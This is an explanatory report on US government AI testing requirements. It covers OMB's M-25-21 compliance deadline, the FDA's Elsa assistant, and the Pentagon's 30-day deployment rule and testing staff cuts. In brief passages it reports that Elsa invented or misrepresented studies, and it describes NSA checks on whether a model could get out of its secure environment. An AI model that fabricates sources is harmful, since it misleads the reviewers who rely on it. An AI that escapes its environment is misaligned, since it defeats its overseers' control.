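Agencies had to stop using any system that did not meet these requirements by the deadline. This makes M-25-21 an unusual test gate, because many of the systems were already running and their "pre-deployment" tests came after deployment.

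The testing requirement is also fairly weak. OMB set no minimum score, and each agency designs its own test and judges the result. When a vendor won't share its code or model, the agency can query the system and observe the answers, or it can send test data to the vendor and accept the vendor's results, which comes close to letting the vendor certify itself. In a separate passage on buying AI, OMB encouraged but did not require agencies to check that vendors had not trained their systems on the test data. Such a check might have exposed eClinicalWorks and its sixteen drug codes.

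Agencies also had three lawful ways to avoid some or all of the work:

- *Pilot*: a limited trial is exempt if the chief AI officer approves it. People should be able to opt out where possible.
- *Waiver*: the chief AI officer can drop a requirement for a particular system, after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.
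- *Reclassification*: an official can decide that a system is not high-impact after all.

### What agencies did by April 2026

The trade news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet an AI risk management deadline. The responses in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* range from full compliance to no reply.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reported full compliance | Veterans Affairs, for 90 deployed systems |
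| Paused or stopped systems | Labor; NASA |
| Moved systems back to pre-deployment status or retired them | Veterans Affairs, four systems |
| Reclassified systems as not high-impact | Energy, two systems; Environmental Protection Agency, one |
| Took a waiver | Energy, one system |
| Left some requirements unfinished | Environmental Protection Agency; NASA; State |
| Posted no update and did not reply | Transportation; Commerce; Justice; Homeland Security; Health and Human Services |

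The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, had the most to do. Its 90 systems include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it filled in all nine compliance fields for each system. Without a head start from similar rules that the Biden administration issued in March 2024, it would have had to finish one system every four days for a year. Even so, the department had earlier told GAO that it found federal AI policies difficult to comply with. A completed field means that the department reports having tested a system, but it does not show how often the software misses a tumour.

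The four systems that the department withdrew are better evidence that the deadline had some force. They were only about 4 per cent of the total, if the original total was 94, and nobody has said whether they failed a test or never had one. Either way, the department stopped relying on systems that had not passed a test, which is the purpose of requiring one. Labor also paused or discontinued systems that fell short, and NASA removed some from its list.

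Reclassification is harder to judge. The Energy Department relabelled two Microsoft products at its Oak Ridge laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, which freed them from the requirements. That may well have been right, because Copilot for Microsoft 365 is an office assistant that summarises emails and drafts documents, and its output is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. If so, the original label was wrong and the deadline prompted someone to correct it. The same reasoning applies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which relabelled a records management system.

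But relabelling would also be the easiest way to avoid the requirements for a system that did belong in the high-impact group. No outside body has to approve the change. The chief AI officer can overrule it, and OMB can ask to see the paperwork, but OMB also gave chief AI officers the job of promoting adoption. The obvious safeguard is that agencies must publish a summary of each decision, which lets outsiders object.

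The EPA's one remaining deployed high-impact system had not met all the requirements, so under the memo the agency should have stopped using it. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the EPA was still confirming the status of its systems and would take any corrective action needed. A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but NASA's own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring rules as still in development.

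The Energy Department's chief AI officer waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had not classed the tool as high-impact. Most agencies did not mention waivers. Of the ways agencies could avoid the requirements, waivers would be the most useful for outsiders to track, because each one needs a written reason. But agencies had little need for waivers when they could reclassify a system or miss the deadline without a penalty.

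The Department of Homeland Security posted nothing. It uses an app called Mobile Fortify, which lets agents photograph a person and match the face against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said this was no excuse, since everyone had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said agencies had effectively had two years, because OMB had kept many of the Biden-era requirements.

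### The FDA's assistant

An agency could also launch a new system during the one-year grace period. On 8 May 2025 Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, announced that every part of the agency would be using generative AI by 30 June. The FDA had just finished a pilot with some of its scientific reviewers. The announcement included one reviewer's account of doing three days' work in minutes, but no figures on how often the tool was wrong. The FDA released the assistant, called Elsa, on 2 June, four weeks early.

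In July, CNN reported that six current and former officials found Elsa useful for meeting notes, summaries and draft emails. Three employees said it had also invented studies or misrepresented real ones, and staff complained that it could not open many of the documents reviewers need. Makary said he had not heard those complaints and that nobody had to use Elsa. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up.

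These few anonymous accounts come from the first weeks, so they can't show how often Elsa made mistakes or whether it has improved. They also don't prove that the deadline caused the mistakes, since language models released without a deadline also invented references in 2025. A longer pilot would at least have given the FDA an error rate. The agency reviews drugs against target dates, and as a date approaches, reviewers have more reason to use a tool like Elsa but less time to check its references.

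M-25-21 might not have covered any of this. An assistant that summarises papers for a reviewer may not count as a principal basis for the decision, and assessing drug applications is not clearly on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, was one of the agencies with no public update in April 2026.

### Thirty days to field a model

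The Department of War (2026), as the administration has called the Defense Department since 2025, set out its approach in a six-page strategy memo dated 9 January 2026. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, directed the armed forces to become "AI-first". The memo started seven "pace-setting projects", from swarms of drones to office software, and users had to give a first demonstration of each one within six months. Four of its provisions bear on testing:

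- The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on AI, must arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. This "shall be a primary procurement criterion" for buying models in future.
- Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that the department must eliminate, alongside limits on data sharing, contracting rules and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks.
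- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and pass other obstacles up for a quick decision.
- The CDAO must measure how fast the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for the mission. Decisions about future funding will rest mainly on the measures of use and mission impact.

In a speech that month at SpaceX's headquarters, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers to testing and contracting as operational risks and was "blowing up these barriers" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

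The memo's wording is a little milder than the rhetoric. It requires a capacity to deploy within 30 days but does not require anyone to field every new model. A blocker in the testing system could be a duplicate form rather than a test. The board can't set aside tests that Congress requires, such as those for major weapons, but it can set aside the department's own policies, which contain most AI-specific rules.

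| | Civilian agencies | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| What is due | Testing, assessment and monitoring of high-impact AI | The ability to deploy the latest models |
| Date | 3 April 2026 | 30 days after each public release |
| If the work is late | The agency must stop using the system | The vendor looks worse as a supplier, and the obstacle goes to the board |
| Who can waive a requirement | The agency's chief AI officer, in writing, for one system | The Barrier Removal Board, for any non-statutory requirement |
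| Public record of waivers | Required | Not mentioned in the memo |

M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems, but it covers the Pentagon's other AI. FedScoop checked what civilian agencies had done by April, but the public cannot do the same for the Pentagon because OMB exempted it from listing its individual AI uses.

The buying rule also changes which vendors win. If one company can deliver a secure version of its model in three weeks and another wants ten weeks to test how its model handles military documents, the first will score better on a primary criterion, even if its model is less reliable. The memo's measures could correct for this if "mission impact" includes mistakes, but Hegseth explicitly named speed and use, not errors. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this imbalance between visible and invisible work.

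A further clause required that, within 180 days, contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and abandoned plans to offer its model Claude to staff. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled the label illegal, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. A vendor that believed its model was not reliable enough for some military task therefore could not prohibit that use in the contract without risking the sale.

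### The argument for speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "speed wins". He says the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "imperfect alignment". In AI research, a badly aligned system pursues something other than what its makers or users intend, so he may have been accepting a safety risk. Or he may have meant imperfect agreement between the department's many offices, which would be an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy.

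The more practical argument is that commercial models improve so quickly that a slow approval process delivers old ones. In a hypothetical example, a vendor releases a better model every four months and approval takes seven months. Staff get each model when it is seven months old and use it for four months until the next one arrives, so the model they use is nine months old on average. If approval took one month, the average age would be three months. Hegseth also wrote that models are becoming more robust as well as smarter. If he is right, slow testing keeps staff using a version that makes more mistakes. Kalra and Groves made a similar argument about self-driving cars.

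As with the cars, someone has to test whether the new version is better at the task. A new model can write better code than the old one but be worse at summarising maintenance logs, and this would not show up in tests of the old version.

Thirty days may be enough to test a model for rare but serious errors. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing, at least once, a serious error that occurs in one answer out of 1,000, the department needs about 3,000 answers, which a computer can collect in a day. If an expert takes five minutes to check each answer, the checking takes 250 hours, or about two weeks for three people. Thirty days is therefore plenty if the questions and the experts are ready when the model comes out, but far too short if somebody first has to design the test, find the data and clear the staff.

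The number of uses is the harder problem. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Retesting all of them for each new model, at 250 hours per use, would take 94,500 hours, or about 47 people working for a year. The true figure would be far lower, since many of those uses, such as automatic target recognition, don't need to run on a commercial language model. Even so, the number of uses makes a permanent testing staff more important under a 30-day rule than it was under the old, slower process.

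Senior officers including Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, have urged care, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Experts quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* said the new office tools were promising but carried risks unless users stay vigilant. The department's earlier doctrine was that safeguards speed up adoption, because soldiers hesitate to use systems they don't trust. The THAAD anti-missile programme supports that view, since its managers cut ground tests and finished years late.

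By September 2026 the Pentagon was defending its pace against calls from the AI industry to slow down. The Pentagon's top AI officer called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

### The first models took longer

The best evidence of how the pressure affected testing comes from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for AI tools. It opened in December 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini, for a workforce of about three million. In his letter introducing it, Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and start using it immediately, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

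In his January speech Hegseth promised that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would be added to the site later that month. It arrived on 31 August, seven months late and on the same day as ChatGPT. Work on a military version of ChatGPT had begun in February, and in June an OpenAI official had expected it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

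Security testing took up at least part of that time. A former defence official described the process to Nextgov as "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds a separate environment for the model. The National Security Agency then looks for ways attackers could get into it or the model could get out. ChatGPT and Grok both received approval at Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. So in the two cases with known dates, the launch was late but the security testing still took place, the opposite of what the memo's critics feared.

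Those cases are weak evidence about the 30-day rule, though. Engineers have to build the secure environment only once, and later versions of the same model could pass through it far more quickly. The deadline would then put pressure on the testing of updates, which attract less attention than a launch. The tests in those cases were also about protecting data, and a model that keeps every document secret can still make errors such as misreading a shipping table.

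The stakes on GenAI.mil are also lower than in combat. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the site's models for fighting, and the department was testing other tools for that. Staff can stop using an office assistant that works badly, so adoption is easy to reverse. Gans found that learning by use can justify an early start under that condition. Graham reported that the site had more than two million users in a single week by late September, so any common fault should have had plenty of chances to appear.

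### Three posts out of ten

The people who would notice such faults are scarce. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, examines the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A division of the CDAO runs the programme, with the task of speeding up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring.

That division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the rest during its restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 pieces of work in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were unfinished, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

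The army, navy and other branches test their own systems, so some testing happens even though the central office is understaffed. But that office is supposed to give them guidance and common tools. A Marine Corps respondent told the auditors that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and an Air Force respondent said that vendors of proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

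The Responsible AI Working Council, where the branches were meant to solve such problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed this to other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department said they had difficulties during the gap that the council could have helped with. The council has met since then but still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and the auditors warned that it could stop meeting again.

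The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the results:

- Seven said that somebody would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. Three did not know.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles.
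- Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards actual oversight activities.

The auditors stressed that ten uses out of at least 378 cannot represent the whole department, and a respondent who didn't know about monitoring may have been the wrong person to ask. The dates matter more for the question of deadlines. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, and the survey ran from June to August 2025, so neither the end of the meetings nor the survey's findings can be an effect of the January 2026 strategy. They show the condition of the safeguards when the 30-day rule arrived.

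Under the reorganisation, the CDAO, which is responsible for safe AI, has answered since August 2025 to the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary also set up and oversees the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive the CDAO's rules. The department accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but set no date for either.

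### Fewer people to check the weapons

A second set of testers should check AI that goes into a major weapon. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which is independent of the managers who build weapons, has overseen realistic weapons testing for more than forty years. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff.

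GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) traces the effects. Adding up the authorised civilian posts that it lists by area gives the totals below.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
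| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office lost two thirds of its posts in a month and had recovered to about half by January. Its oversight list also shrank, for several reasons, from 265 weapons programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the load still rose from about three programmes per civilian post to nearly four. Officials who assess individual weapons told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They saw a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

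The auditors found that the cuts had streamlined some processes, and an office with 89 posts may have had more than it needed. But GAO had reported in 2015 that the oversight added only limited cost and time, so there was little delay to remove.

Staff also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by sending weapons through a faster purchasing route, known as the middle tier, but the auditors reported no case of this. It is also unclear how many of the 173 programmes contain AI.

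### One policy, two effects

Hegseth cut the testing office more than seven months before he wrote the strategy memo that set the 30-day rule, so the rule did not cause the loss of testers. Both probably came from the same policy, based on the view that the Pentagon has too many procedures and moves too slowly.

A government that sets a short deadline may also value testing less, and might have tested less even without the deadline. This makes it hard to compare governments that set deadlines with those that do not. If the Pentagon's AI systems are tested less thoroughly in 2028 than in 2024, it will be unclear whether the cause is the 30-day rule, the staff shortage or the attitude behind both. One way to separate these causes would be to compare commercial AI models, which the 30-day rule covers, with ordinary weapons software, which it does not. The staff shortage would have affected both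 kinds of system, though not necessarily equally.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that orders the security agencies to adopt AI faster. But it also requires the systems they field to be "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Small Wars Journal reports that the memorandum also calls for standardised methods for testing and evaluation. Under the Biden administration, AI companies voluntarily submitted their frontier models to a civilian standards body for testing. The new approach moves the testing into the security agencies and writes it into contracts.

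Two former officials were fairly positive about the memorandum's text in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, read it as a demand for both speed and safeguards, with tests before deployment and the power to cut off a system that goes wrong. He added that such a standard is only as good as the means of checking it, and wanted Congress to fund independent evaluation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out the memorandum.

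The memorandum also gave the Pentagon ninety days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Unless Congress writes the directive's safeguards into law, they remain department policy, the kind of rule the Barrier Removal Board can waive.

### Skipped tests and unreported failures

Nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether it is using any model without a test that the model would otherwise have had. To find out, an auditor would need the board's decisions, a list of the models fielded since January 2026, and the tests the old rules would have required for each. There seems to be no public list of the board's waivers. The delays to Grok and ChatGPT are reassuring about one kind of test, on unclassified systems. There is no similar evidence for the classified networks, where the more dangerous uses are and where Hegseth also wants the latest models.

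Reports of failures are just as scarce. The auditors' published findings cover staff, meetings and procedures, and include no count of harmful errors by military AI. Three of ten respondents were unsure whether anyone would monitor their system's output, so the lack of reported failures is weak evidence that the systems work.

Public evidence about AI in civilian agencies is also limited. M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor high-impact systems for harm, but not to publish what they find. Most of what the public knows about Elsa's mistakes came from employees who spoke to reporters. Agencies may not be sharing what they learn with one another. GAO found that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the government's central purchasing agency had no policy requiring them to collect lessons from buying AI, including which testing requirements to put in a contract.
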